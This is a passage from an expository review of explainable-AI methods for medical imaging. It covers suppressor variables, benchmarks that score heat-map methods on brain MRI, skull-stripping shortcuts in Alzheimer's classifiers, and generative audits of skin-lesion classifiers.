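Shapley values, which average the effect of revealing an input over all possible orders, again come in two versions. If the calculation ignores the correlation between the channels, each channel's score is its weight times its reading. For this reading, the suppressor gets all the credit for the correct answer, and the informative channel counts against that answer. Taking the correlation into account reduces the suppressor's score but does not remove it. Revealing the suppressor first leaves the expected output at zero, as it should. Revealing it second changes the expected output,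 because it shows how much of the informative channel's reading was noise. The Shapley value averages these two effects.

The shortest path to the decision boundary follows the direction of the weights, so the counterfactual changes both channels by about the same amount. A user might conclude that channel 2 influences which hand the person imagines moving.

Some methods do assign the suppressor zero importance. These include the activation pattern and a version of the Shapley value that divides up the share of the label's variation that the model explains. All of them use the correlations in the training data as well as the model, whereas most of the methods that fail rely mainly on the model.

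Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) found in an earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, that most of the methods they tested could not distinguish informative pixels from suppressors. These included layer-wise relevance propagation, the method used to make the horse maps. The models were again linear, so their complexity did not cause the failures.

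Readable models have the same problem, as Haufe and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A rising curve in the pneumonia model could be there to correct another variable, though a reader would naturally take it to mean that its own variable goes with a higher risk of death. Clinicians who flattened such a curve, as they could with asthma, would remove the correction and make the predictions worse. In a model with few variables, someone can investigate each one, but a variable that survives the selection may still be a suppressor.

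### Faithfulness and association

One can object to calling these scores errors, because the decoder does depend on channel 2. Changing the channel's reading changes the decoder's answer, and scrambling the channel lowers its accuracy by 16 points. An explanation that gives channel 2 a score of zero hides this dependence. On this view, an explanation should be *faithful*, meaning that it should show what the model's output depends on, whether or not those inputs are informative. Researchers often test faithfulness by removing the inputs with the highest scores and checking that performance drops. Haufe and colleagues object that removing a suppressor also makes performance drop, so the test rewards methods that highlight suppressors. Someone who wants a faithful explanation would reply that the test should reward those methods, because the model does depend on suppressors.

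Haufe and colleagues give a medical example that helps to judge the two views, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model has to adjust for age, which makes age a suppressor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that healthy people have a blood pressure of 100 plus half their age, and that the disease adds 20. A healthy 80-year-old and a sick 40-year-old then both have a blood pressure of 140, and a model that uses only blood pressure cannot distinguish them. A model that subtracts 100 and half the age gives every healthy person a score of 0 and every sick person a score of 20.

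Suppose doctors validate this second model against a list of intended features that contains only blood pressure. A faithful explanation shows that age matters a great deal, even though a healthy person gets the same score at every age. The doctors may wrongly conclude that the model treats old age as a sign of the disease, as the biased pneumonia model in Jabbour's study did, and reject it. If they had the developers remove age and retrain, the new model would mistake healthy old people for sick ones. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about protected attributes such as sex or race, which a model may weight in order to remove their influence from the other inputs.

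The activation pattern would give age a value of zero, and the doctors would approve the model without learning that it needs the patient's correct age. If a hospital's software stored a missing age as zero, much as the hospitals in the pneumonia data had stored normal heart rates, a healthy 80-year-old would get a score of 40. In a population whose blood pressure rises less with age, the model would subtract too much and miss older patients who have the disease. A faithful explanation at least draws attention to age, the variable behind both failures.

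Relying on the pattern can also lead to approving a model that should fail. The pneumonia model from the beginning detects only a marker on the film, which appears on 90 percent of positive and 10 percent of negative films. Suppose that a cloudy patch appears in the lungs on all positive films and on no others. If the model's output is 1 with the marker and 0 without it, the covariance with this output is 0.25 for the marker and 0.20 for the patch. The pattern would highlight the lungs almost as strongly as the marker, although the model does not use the lungs at all. The patch is associated with the label, so this result does not violate the statistical association property.

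Validation therefore needs both kinds of explanation. A faithful method, or better an intervention test, can show that the output depends on an unexpected input. Developers can then check whether that input predicts the label by itself. If it does not, it is probably a suppressor, and they should ask whether its relation to the other inputs will hold at the next hospital. If it does, it could be a shortcut or a real sign of the disease that the experts left off their list. The statistical association property cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real sign, because a shortcut is also associated with the label by definition.

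This check can be hard to carry out because, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge, real suppressors are rarely perfectly independent of the label. Age, for example, is at least weakly associated with most diseases. In an image, a single pixel may also carry very little information about the label even when it belongs to an important shape.

### Attempts at repair

Several researchers have tried to extend the activation pattern to models that are not linear. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a method called PatternLocal, which explains one prediction at a time. It first fits a small linear model around the input, as LIME does. It then goes back to the training data, gives more weight to examples that resemble the input, and calculates how each feature varies with the small model's output:

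$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}_\Pi[h(x), \tilde{y}]}{\text{Var}_\Pi[\tilde{y}] + \lambda}$$

Here $h(x)$ is a simplified version of a training example, such as an image divided into patches, and $\tilde{y}$ is the small model's output for it. The subscript $\Pi$ means that examples are weighted by similarity, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the result stable when few examples are similar. Apart from these additions, the formula is the same as the one for the activation pattern.

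The researchers illustrate this with two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a disturbance $d$. The label is +1 if the signals have the same sign and −1 otherwise. The model's inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, so it needs $x_3$ to remove the disturbance from the other two. LIME, the gradient and a Shapley method gave $x_3$ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

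This example also shows a gap in the statistical association property. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone helps to predict the label, because the signal in the other is as likely to be positive as negative. If the property is read literally, a method could not mark any of the three inputs as important, including the two that contain the signals. A criterion for models that combine features would have to consider features together, but suppressors are also informative in combination, so they would be harder to exclude.

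Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which small shapes on a noisy background determined the label. It usually located the shapes more accurately than the other methods. When the shapes could move and rotate in front of smooth, correlated noise, PatternLocal did better than the other explanation methods, but simple edge filters, which ignore the model, performed as well or better. The researchers attribute the filters' success to the shapes' sharp outlines. The filters failed in examples from brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack such outlines.

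The comparison probably overstates how well all the explanation methods work, because the researchers tuned each one on images for which they knew the right answer. A hospital checking a new model has no such images. PatternLocal also needs enough training examples similar to the one it explains, and the images have to line up so that the same patch shows the same part of the body. Privacy rules may keep the training data from the people who validate the model. Gjølbye and colleagues say that the maps can still be wrong and should be treated as only suggestive. Because PatternLocal relies on the same kind of covariance as the activation pattern, it can presumably also highlight a real sign of disease that merely accompanies the shortcut a model uses.

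Haufe and colleagues think that such repairs will remain piecemeal as long as researchers invent a method first and look for uses afterwards. LIME's developers, for example, never defined which features the method should highlight, so there was no standard for judging its output. Haufe and colleagues propose first asking the people who need an explanation what they want to know. A developer may want a list of all inputs that affect the output so that the rest can be dropped, whereas a doctor may want to know whether the model relies on something with no biological connection to the disease. Researchers would turn each question into a formal problem, design a method to solve it, analyse that method mathematically and test it on data with a known answer. Only then would they work on other qualities, such as keeping the explanation stable when the input changes slightly.

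Stating a problem formally can also show that it cannot be solved with the available data. Haufe and colleagues cite work on recommending changes that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. In general, making such recommendations requires complete knowledge of how the variables cause one another, which cannot be obtained from observational data alone.

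## Brain MRI: scoring explanation methods where the answer is known

In the two-channel example, one can calculate which channel carries the signal and check each explanation against it, but nobody can do this for a deep network that takes in a whole brain scan. If a heat map highlights an unexpected part of the brain, the network may have learned something unexpected or the explanation method may have failed, and the map looks the same in both cases.

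Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* with a network that predicts a person's age from an MRI scan. Such networks tend to overestimate the age of people with diseases that damage the brain, and researchers want to know which brain changes cause this. In multiple sclerosis, one possible cause is that the disease enlarges the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities inside the brain.

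The researchers compared heat maps for 142 patients with those for matched healthy people. In the maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the ventricles raised the predicted age more in patients than in healthy people, so the network seemed to treat the disease as ageing. In the maps from SmoothGrad, DeepLift and input × gradient, the ventricles mattered less in patients, as if the network had learned to discount the disease. Retraining the network from a different random start produced the same disagreement.

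Siegel and colleagues conclude that the two accounts cannot both be true. This doesn't automatically follow, because SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the output is to each voxel, while LRP divides the output among the voxels. A region can contribute much of the output even if the output isn't sensitive to small changes there. But DeepLift also divides up the prediction, relative to a reference scan, and it agreed with SmoothGrad. At least some of these maps were probably misleading, and it was impossible to tell which by looking at them.

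### Lesions planted in healthy brains

Researchers can find out which explanation methods to trust by testing them on a task with an *explanation ground truth*, where the location of the predictive signal is known. Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) built such a task in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*. They took slices from MRI scans of about 1,000 healthy young adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice. The lesions resembled the bright spots that often appear in ageing brains. They were round in half of the slices and irregular in the other half, and a network had to tell the two kinds of slice apart.

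The researchers scored each map by its precision. If the lesions in a slice cover $n$ pixels, precision is the share of the map's $n$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\text{Top}_n \cap L|}{n}$$

Here $L$ is the set of lesion pixels and $\text{Top}_n$ is the set of highest-scoring pixels.

Medical datasets are often small, so developers commonly take a network already trained on another task (pre-training) and adjust some or all of its layers (fine-tuning). Oliveira and colleagues compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with networks pre-trained to tell men's brain scans from women's. The ImageNet networks classified the lesions more accurately. But among networks of similar accuracy, every explanation method produced better maps for those pre-trained on brain scans. A developer who chooses the more accurate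 network may therefore get one that is harder to check.

The quality of the maps also ranged from very good to very poor across individual slices, even though the researchers scored only the 2,371 test slices that all the networks had classified correctly. A method that does well on average can therefore mislead a doctor about a particular patient.

Some of the low scores may be unfair, however, because all the lesions in a slice have the same shape and a network could get the answer from just one. If a slice has four lesions of equal size and the network uses one, a map that correctly highlights only that lesion has a precision of about 0.25. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), whose platform *EXACT* collects this and similar benchmarks, recommend also calculating the share of a map's total score that falls inside the lesions, which would be 1 for the same map.

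Siegel and colleagues object instead that planting lesions changes the scans. The network learns to detect an artificial pattern, and a method that finds this pattern might not find the subtle differences that occur in real brains.

### Confining the signal to one region of an unaltered scan

Siegel and colleagues used unmodified scans and changed what the networks had to predict. The scans, about 45,000 of them, came from the UK Biobank, a large British health study that also provides measurements of individual brain regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus deep in the brain. A network should need to use the caudate to predict this volume. But people with large brains tend to have large caudates, so the network could also estimate the volume from the rest of the brain, and a map that highlighted other regions might be correct.

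To prevent this, the researchers removed from each measurement everything that other regions could predict. They collected up to 444 measurements of other regions and used principal component analysis to condense them into summary scores, which capture shared variation such as overall brain size. They then subtracted the part of the original measurement that these scores explained:

$$\tilde{y}_i = y_i - \hat\beta_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat\beta_k\, p_{ik}$$

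Here $y_i$ is the volume of person $i$'s caudate, $p_{ik}$ is the person's value on summary score $k$, and the $\hat\beta$ values come from a linear regression. The remainder $\tilde{y}_i$ is how much larger or smaller the caudate is than the summary scores predict. The researchers chose $K$, the number of summary scores, by eye, increasing it until only voxels in and around the target region correlated with the remainder. $K$ ranged from 15 for the brain stem to 425 for the area of one fold of the cortex.

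These ten corrected measurements formed the first of four stages. The second stage used two "artificial diseases", each defined by two measurements. A person had the first disease if a fold called the gyrus rectus had a large area and the caudate was small. The networks diagnosed the two diseases with accuracies of 83 and 80 percent, though calling everyone healthy would have been right about 75 percent of the time. In the third stage, a network predicted the total volume of a person's white matter lesions, and the correct explanation was a map of those lesions drawn by separate software.

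In the fourth stage, the network predicted age, for which nobody knows the correct map. The researchers checked how many of the 17 highest-scoring regions were among 17 that earlier studies had linked to ageing. This tests only whether a map is plausible, because a network could predict age from other regions, and a map that correctly showed them would score badly.

To check the first stage, the researchers blanked out the target region in every scan and trained new networks on the result. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. It fell from 0.88 to 0.03 for the caudate and from 0.27 to 0 for the thickness of a small fold in the insula, but only from 0.77 to 0.31 for the brain stem. The size of the blanked-out area is uncertain, because the paper gives the margin around each region as 2 mm in one place and 20 mm in another. If the margin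 was 20 mm, the check would give little evidence of where in that neighbourhood the signal lies.

The check by Siegel and colleagues doesn't establish their claim that any importance outside the target region must now be an error of the explanation method. A network has to look at the rest of the brain to judge whether a caudate is large for that brain, so the rest of the brain is a suppressor variable. Removing the informative channel from the two-channel decoder would also reduce it to guessing, even though the decoder relies just as heavily on the other channel. Siegel and colleagues, whose group includes Stefan Haufe, acknowledge in their supplement that the correction introduces suppressors. They reply that in medicine a map should highlight the regions directly related to what the network predicts. That is a reasonable goal, but some of the "false positives" in their results could then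 be faithful descriptions of the network. Blanking out everything except the target region would show how much the networks need the rest of the brain.

### How Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad work

Grad-CAM was the most common explanation method for brain scans in two reviews that Siegel and colleagues consulted, with LRP second. It uses the *feature maps* of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Each feature map records how strongly a pattern that the network has learned is present at each position. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight and adds them up:

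$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_v \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_v}, \qquad G_v = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_v\right)$$

Here $A^k_v$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $v$, $Z$ is the number of positions, and $f$ is the network's output. The weight $w_k$ is the average effect on the output of a slight increase in feature map $k$. If two feature maps have weights of 2 and −1 and values of 3 and 4 at some position, that position gets a score of $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 4 = 2$. Negative totals become zero. The last layer has far fewer positions than the scan has voxels, so enlarging the result to the scan's size makes it blurry.

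SmoothGrad works on the voxels themselves. The gradient of a deep network can change abruptly between almost identical scans, which makes plain gradient maps look speckled. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the scan several times and averages the gradients:

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $x$ is the scan, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Siegel and colleagues used 20 noisy copies. For all methods, they then ignored the signs of the scores, smoothed the maps and kept only the highest 1 percent of values.

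### Scores for each method

The main score in the study, *relevance mass accuracy*, is the ratio that the EXACT platform also recommends:

$$\text{RMA} = \frac{\text{total score inside the correct region}}{\text{total score in the whole map}}$$

The *true positive rate* is the share of cases in which the correct region was among the three highest-scoring brain regions. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases in which a map had scores more than 2 cm from the correct region that were above the 99th percentile of the scores within 2 cm of it.

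The table gives the two rates for eight of the ten corrected measurements. The researchers tested four versions of LRP, and the last column shows the lowest and highest rates among them.

| Measurement | True positives, SmoothGrad | True positives, Grad-CAM (last layer) | False positives, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.11–0.45 |
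| Putamen, brightness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.26–0.48 |
| Caudate, volume | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.41–0.72 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.86–0.99 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.63–0.86 |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.23–0.35 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.08–0.22 |

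SmoothGrad almost always found the correct region. Grad-CAM found the caudate in 84 percent of cases but never found the nearby putamen. Using an earlier layer gives a sharper map but did not solve the problem. Applying Grad-CAM to the third of the network's four groups of layers raised the rate for the pallidum to 90 percent but lowered it for the caudate to 8 percent. For thickness in the insula, all four versions of LRP gave high scores to areas far from the target in at least 86 percent of cases.

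SmoothGrad also had a significantly higher relevance mass accuracy than Grad-CAM and every version of LRP. The paper's charts of this measure rescale the scores within each task so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. They show how the methods rank, but a method can get a 1 without being accurate. The pattern was the same when the researchers repeated the main analysis with another kind of network, DenseNet-121.

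Suppressors are unlikely to explain most of LRP's false positives. In the two-channel example, the gradient gave the suppressor as much weight as the signal, so a gradient method like SmoothGrad should also have highlighted any region that the networks used heavily as a suppressor, but it rarely did. The networks may still have used suppressors slightly throughout the rest of the brain. The results can't rule this out, because the researchers discarded the lowest 99 percent of scores, which would have removed such faint ones.

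### Why the ranking reversed on photographs

Siegel and colleagues also ran the methods on 7,769 ImageNet photographs, using outlines of the main object as the correct answer. LRP and Grad-CAM had high relevance mass accuracy, and SmoothGrad did worse. They attribute the reversal to a "domain mismatch", meaning that developers designed and tuned LRP and Grad-CAM for photographs.

Grad-CAM relies on the last layer because networks for photographs tend to build up objects there from simpler parts, such as edges and shapes. A white matter lesion is a group of unusually bright voxels with no such parts, and it is often too small for Grad-CAM's coarse map. Developers of LRP chose rules that produce crisp outlines of objects, and these rules may shift importance towards sharp boundaries such as the edges of the ventricles. Some of the rules also ignore or give less weight to evidence that lowers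 the output, which may help locate a dog in a photograph but distort the explanation of a predicted volume. Input × gradient, which is equivalent to the simplest LRP rule, did well on the brain scans, so Siegel and colleagues blame the choice of rules rather than LRP itself.

The explanation is plausible, but the photograph and brain tests differ in more than the kind of image. The photograph network chose among classes, whereas most of the brain networks predicted a number. The object outlines are also a weaker ground truth than the corrected measurements. A network may recognise an object partly by its background, as the horse classifier did with the source text, and an explanation method that correctly showed this would get a lower score.

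### Whether SmoothGrad is safe to use for validation

Siegel and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad for trustworthy explanations of brain scans. Their results support using it to locate a signal that is known to be in one place. Validating a diagnostic model is harder, because it requires finding out whether the model uses a shortcut alongside, or instead of, the signs of disease. None of the corrected measurements had a competing shortcut, because the researchers deliberately removed such correlations. They warn that models trained on real data may learn differences between scanners or groups of patients.

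The artificial diseases come closest to the harder task because each has two sources. But the study scored these maps by relevance mass accuracy, with a mask covering both regions. A map that showed only the caudate and missed the gyrus rectus could get a perfect score. If the gyrus rectus had been a shortcut, the same map would have led an expert to approve the model.

SmoothGrad also doesn't solve the problem of suppressors. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights for every possible input, so averaging it over noisy copies changes nothing:

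$$f(x) = w^\top x \;\Rightarrow\; M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w = w$$

SmoothGrad would therefore highlight the suppressor in the two-channel example, as the plain gradient does. Neither the watermark retest nor Oliveira and colleagues' benchmark included SmoothGrad.

The study doesn't settle the dispute about multiple sclerosis either. It gives a reason to doubt LRP heatmaps that highlight the ventricles, since LRP tends to highlight sharp boundaries whether or not they matter. But LRP did comparatively well when the ventricles were the target. An intervention test would be more direct. One could enlarge the ventricles in a healthy person's scan, make a similar change elsewhere as a control, and compare how much the predicted age rises in each case.

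### Skull-stripping in Alzheimer's classification

Researchers often remove the skull, eyes and neck from brain scans before training, a step called skull-stripping that resembles cropping a chest X-ray to the lungs. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) argue that this step, which might be expected to prevent shortcuts, can create one because it surrounds the brain with a sharp artificial edge whose position depends on the software.

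The dataset contained 990 scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex, all from ADNI, a large North American study. Small networks trained on whole-head scans were 71.1 percent accurate, and networks trained on skull-stripped scans were 81.6 percent accurate.

To find the source of the improvement, the researchers turned each voxel in the scans black or white according to a brightness threshold. This removes the contrast between grey and white matter and leaves only shapes. At the lowest of three thresholds, a skull-stripped brain is little more than a silhouette, while the highest also preserves the ventricles and the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on held-out ADNI scans and scans from Austria.

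| Version of the scan | AUC on ADNI, whole head | AUC on ADNI, skull-stripped | AUC on Austrian scans, whole head | AUC on Austrian scans, skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shades of grey | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Black and white, lowest threshold | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

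On ADNI, the near-silhouettes were almost as useful as the full stripped scans. LRP maps of the networks trained on stripped scans were brightest along the brain's edge. Their correlation was 0.58 with the maps for the near-silhouettes and only 0.13 with those for whole-head scans. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the brain's volume and outline and hardly at all on its texture.

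Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. Siegel and colleagues' results suggest that LRP would highlight a sharp edge in any case. The black-and-white scans show that shape is enough for a new network to make the diagnosis, but not that the original network relied on shape. The experiment with shuffled pixels had the same limitation. The AUC of 0.78 for whole-head scans at the highest threshold shows that much of the improvement is possible without stripping the skull.

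Whether the outline is a shortcut depends on which features the model was intended to use. Brain shrinkage is a real effect of Alzheimer's disease, and doctors already use it in diagnosis. Tinauer and colleagues had hoped the networks would also learn finer tissue changes. An expert who accepts shrinkage as evidence could approve a network that measures it, as long as the measurement works on scans from elsewhere.

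The Austrian results are a reason to doubt that it does. The advantage of skull-stripping almost disappeared there, as the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.73 for stripped scans but stayed about the same for whole-head scans. The researchers processed both datasets identically, but brain volumes after stripping still differed systematically between them, which may explain the fall. This difference can't be the only cause of the lower scores, because two of the black-and-white whole-head versions also dropped almost to chance, even though the volumes of unstripped scans were similar in both datasets. The Austrian patients and healthy people also came from two separate studies, so differences between these studies could have raised or lowered any of the scores.

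Tinauer and colleagues recommend that developers routinely test how sensitive a model is to changes in preprocessing before anyone uses it on patients. For skull-stripping, a developer could move the edge of the brain mask in or out by a voxel and run the trained network again on the same scan. Any change in the diagnosis would then be due to the mask.

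## Skin-lesion classifiers: naming the cues with altered images and dataset audits

In the Alzheimer's study, the heat maps were bright along the edge of the brain, and the researchers could at least guess why an edge might matter. Heat maps of skin images rarely allow such a guess. *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features* (2021) describes a rule for telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Dermatologists score the lesion's asymmetry, border and colours, and the structures visible through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. These four features would be sensible ones for a classifier to use, but they all belong to the same patch of skin. An attribution map that highlights the lesion can't show which of them the classifier used, or whether it used something else there, such as a hair. The map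 also can't single out a pink tint that covers the whole picture, because the tint has no specific location to highlight.

A counterfactual image can show which property a classifier uses, because the image must change visibly before the classifier's output changes. The COVID-19 study had altered X-rays for this purpose, but its generators learned the difference between two groups of X-rays without using the detector. Some of the same researchers then built generators that learn from a specific classifier.

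### Five classifiers and their test images

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), published in a journal later that year as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. In the table, "clinical" images are ordinary photographs, and "dermoscopic" images are taken with a dermatoscope.

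| Classifier | Origin | Intended images | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier | Both kinds | Both kinds, from several collections |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version has European approval | Clinical | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Clinical | Unknown |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Clinical | Unknown |
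| SIIM-ISIC | Simplified copy of a competition winner | Dermoscopic | Dermoscopic |

The researchers extracted the two apps' networks from their Android installation files. The competition winner was too slow to audit because it ran each of its 90 networks on eight flipped or rotated copies of an image, so the researchers trained a version with three networks. Its cross-validation AUC was 0.966, compared with 0.985 for the original. Developers of some other prominent classifiers refused to share their trained models.

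All test images showed either melanomas or benign lesions that resemble them. The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC, a public archive, and 889 clinical photographs from the Fitzpatrick17k collection. They also measured accuracy on 282 photographs from Stanford's clinics, the only set known not to overlap with any classifier's training data. No classifier performed satisfactorily on the Stanford photographs, but these include more skin tones and rarer conditions than the other collections, so the low scores alone don't show what the classifiers had learned.

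### Training a generator against one classifier

The researchers adapted a method called *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*. It trains a generator $G$ that takes an image $x$ and a target $c$ from 0 to 9. The target specifies the output that the classifier $f$ should give for the altered image:

$$f(G(x,c)) \approx \frac{c}{10} + 0.05$$

A target of 0 therefore asks for a version of the lesion that the classifier scores at about 0.05, which is clearly benign, and a target of 9 asks for one that it scores at about 0.95. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

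$$L_G = L_{GAN} + L_f + 3\,L_{cyc}$$

The generators in the COVID-19 study already had $L_{GAN}$, which penalises images that a discriminator identifies as fake, and $L_{cyc}$, which penalises failure to restore the original image after a round trip. Only $L_f$, which is high when the classifier's output misses the target, ties the alterations to the classifier. The original method gave $L_{cyc}$ a weight of 100. The researchers gradually lowered it to 3 so that the alterations would be large enough for people to see.

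They also changed the discriminator, which originally compared an altered image with real images that had received the same score from the classifier. Suppose high-scoring images often contain a ruler, which the classifier does not use. The generator would then learn to add rulers to its "malignant" images, because the discriminator could more easily detect fakes without them. An expert would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on rulers. The new discriminator compares altered images with real images of every score, so adding a ruler no longer helps the generator.

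The researchers trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of the two kinds of image. Each generator produced a benign and a malignant version of every reference image, and the experts compared the two versions with each other. The comparison is still fair if a generator slightly blurs its output, because both versions are blurred.

### From differences in a picture to a list of cues

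Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, described the differences between the two versions in each pair. The researchers first discarded pairs in which both versions fell on the same side of the classifier's decision threshold. The dermatologists then rejected images with visible flaws. To keep the classifiers comparable, a reference image stayed in the study only if its altered versions passed for all five. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

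The dermatologists worked independently, without knowing which image the classifier had scored as malignant or which classifier the pair belonged to. For each pair, they said which image looked more like a melanoma, then listed what differed and in which direction. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, such as "more skin lines". The researchers grouped these phrases into a list of standard terms, which the dermatologists could choose from or add to for the remaining pairs. Because the descriptions began as free text, nobody had to suspect a cue in advance, unlike in the watermark experiments, where the researchers had planted it. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

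The tally is the share of possible observations in which a dermatologist noted a given difference:

$$S_{c,a,d} = \frac{1}{|E|\,|I|}\sum_{e \in E}\sum_{i \in I} s_{e,c,a,d,i}$$

Here $s_{e,c,a,d,i}$ is 1 if dermatologist $e$ noted, in the pair made from image $i$ for classifier $c$, that attribute $a$ was stronger in direction $d$ (the benign or the malignant version), and 0 otherwise. $E$ is the set of dermatologists and $I$ the set of images. Suppose that, over 100 pairs, two dermatologists between them note more hair in the benign version 60 times and in the malignant version 20 times. The scores are 0.30 and 0.10. The researchers called a direction predominant if its score was more than twice the other, so hair would count as a benign cue for this classifier.

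A high score doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on the output, because the score also depends on how many images show the attribute, which changes the generator can easily make, and how well a person can see them. A faint change that strongly affects the classifier could get a low score.

### Accepted and unaccepted cues

Lesion darkness was the most common difference in both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The table lists some of the main results.

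| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Use by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Sign of melanoma |
| Irregular network of pigment | Influenced DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Sign of melanoma |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Influenced some classifiers, mainly SIIM-ISIC | Sign of melanoma |
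| Pinker surrounding skin | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier | No established use |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier | No established use |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones | No established use |

Scanoma and ModelDerm also treated prominent grooves in the surrounding skin as a sign that a lesion was benign. Scanoma mistook one harmless lesion for melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked such grooves. Another of Scanoma's false alarms was more understandable, because the lesion was dark with an irregular network of pigment, and the dermatologists among the researchers said they would have biopsied it. Both errors count the same in an accuracy score, but only the first suggests that the developers should repair the model.

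Some of the unaccepted cues may carry real medical information. Brown spots can indicate age or past exposure to the sun, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair can indicate where on the body the lesion is. DeGrave and colleagues therefore call the relevance of these cues debatable. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior researchers, was firmer about hair, calling the classifier's link "incorrect" in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. As with chest drains, whether a cue is acceptable depends on the model's purpose as well as on the correlation. The researchers did not doubt that lighting and colour balance were irrelevant, as these probably reflected differences in how clinics took or processed the images.

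Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the clinical photographs, and it shifted all five classifiers' predictions towards "malignant". It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The classifiers could be responding to skin tone itself or to shadows or camera settings, since the generators cannot alter these separately. Either would be a concern, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

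The dermatologists were first asked which image looked more like a melanoma, and their answers usually agreed with the classifiers. Scanoma agreed with them most, although other classifiers were more accurate. ModelDerm disagreed with them on dermoscopic images more often than chance would predict, probably because it had never been trained on such images. Accuracy therefore has to be measured separately from agreement with experts about the cues.

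### Tinting the images, and what the generator might add

The researchers could not test most of these cues by intervention, because they knew of no reliable way to add a feature such as an irregular pigment network without altering something else. They could change colour, so they shifted the tint of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount in various directions, such as towards pink, green or blue, and ran the classifiers again. Pinker tints moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The largest average effect of any tint was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1.

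This test confirms that colour affects the classifiers, but it tinted the lesion and the surrounding skin together, so it cannot show that the surrounding skin matters by itself. A classifier could reasonably use that skin to correct for the lighting, so that a mole photographed under a warm lamp isn't treated as redder than it is. The surrounding skin would then be a suppressor variable, and a counterfactual would change it just as the counterfactual in the two-channel decoder changed the uninformative channel. However, a classifier that corrected properly for lighting would give the same answer when the whole image changed tint. These classifiers did not, so their sensitivity to tint is a weakness whether or not they learned it as a shortcut.

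Researchers can also alter the patient's skin before taking an image. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes an experiment by other researchers on a skin-cancer classifier with European approval. They recorded its output before and after someone drew on the skin with the violet ink that surgeons use, and found that the classifier relied partly on the ink. This method avoids unintended changes from image-editing software, but it only works for cues that can safely be applied to a person.

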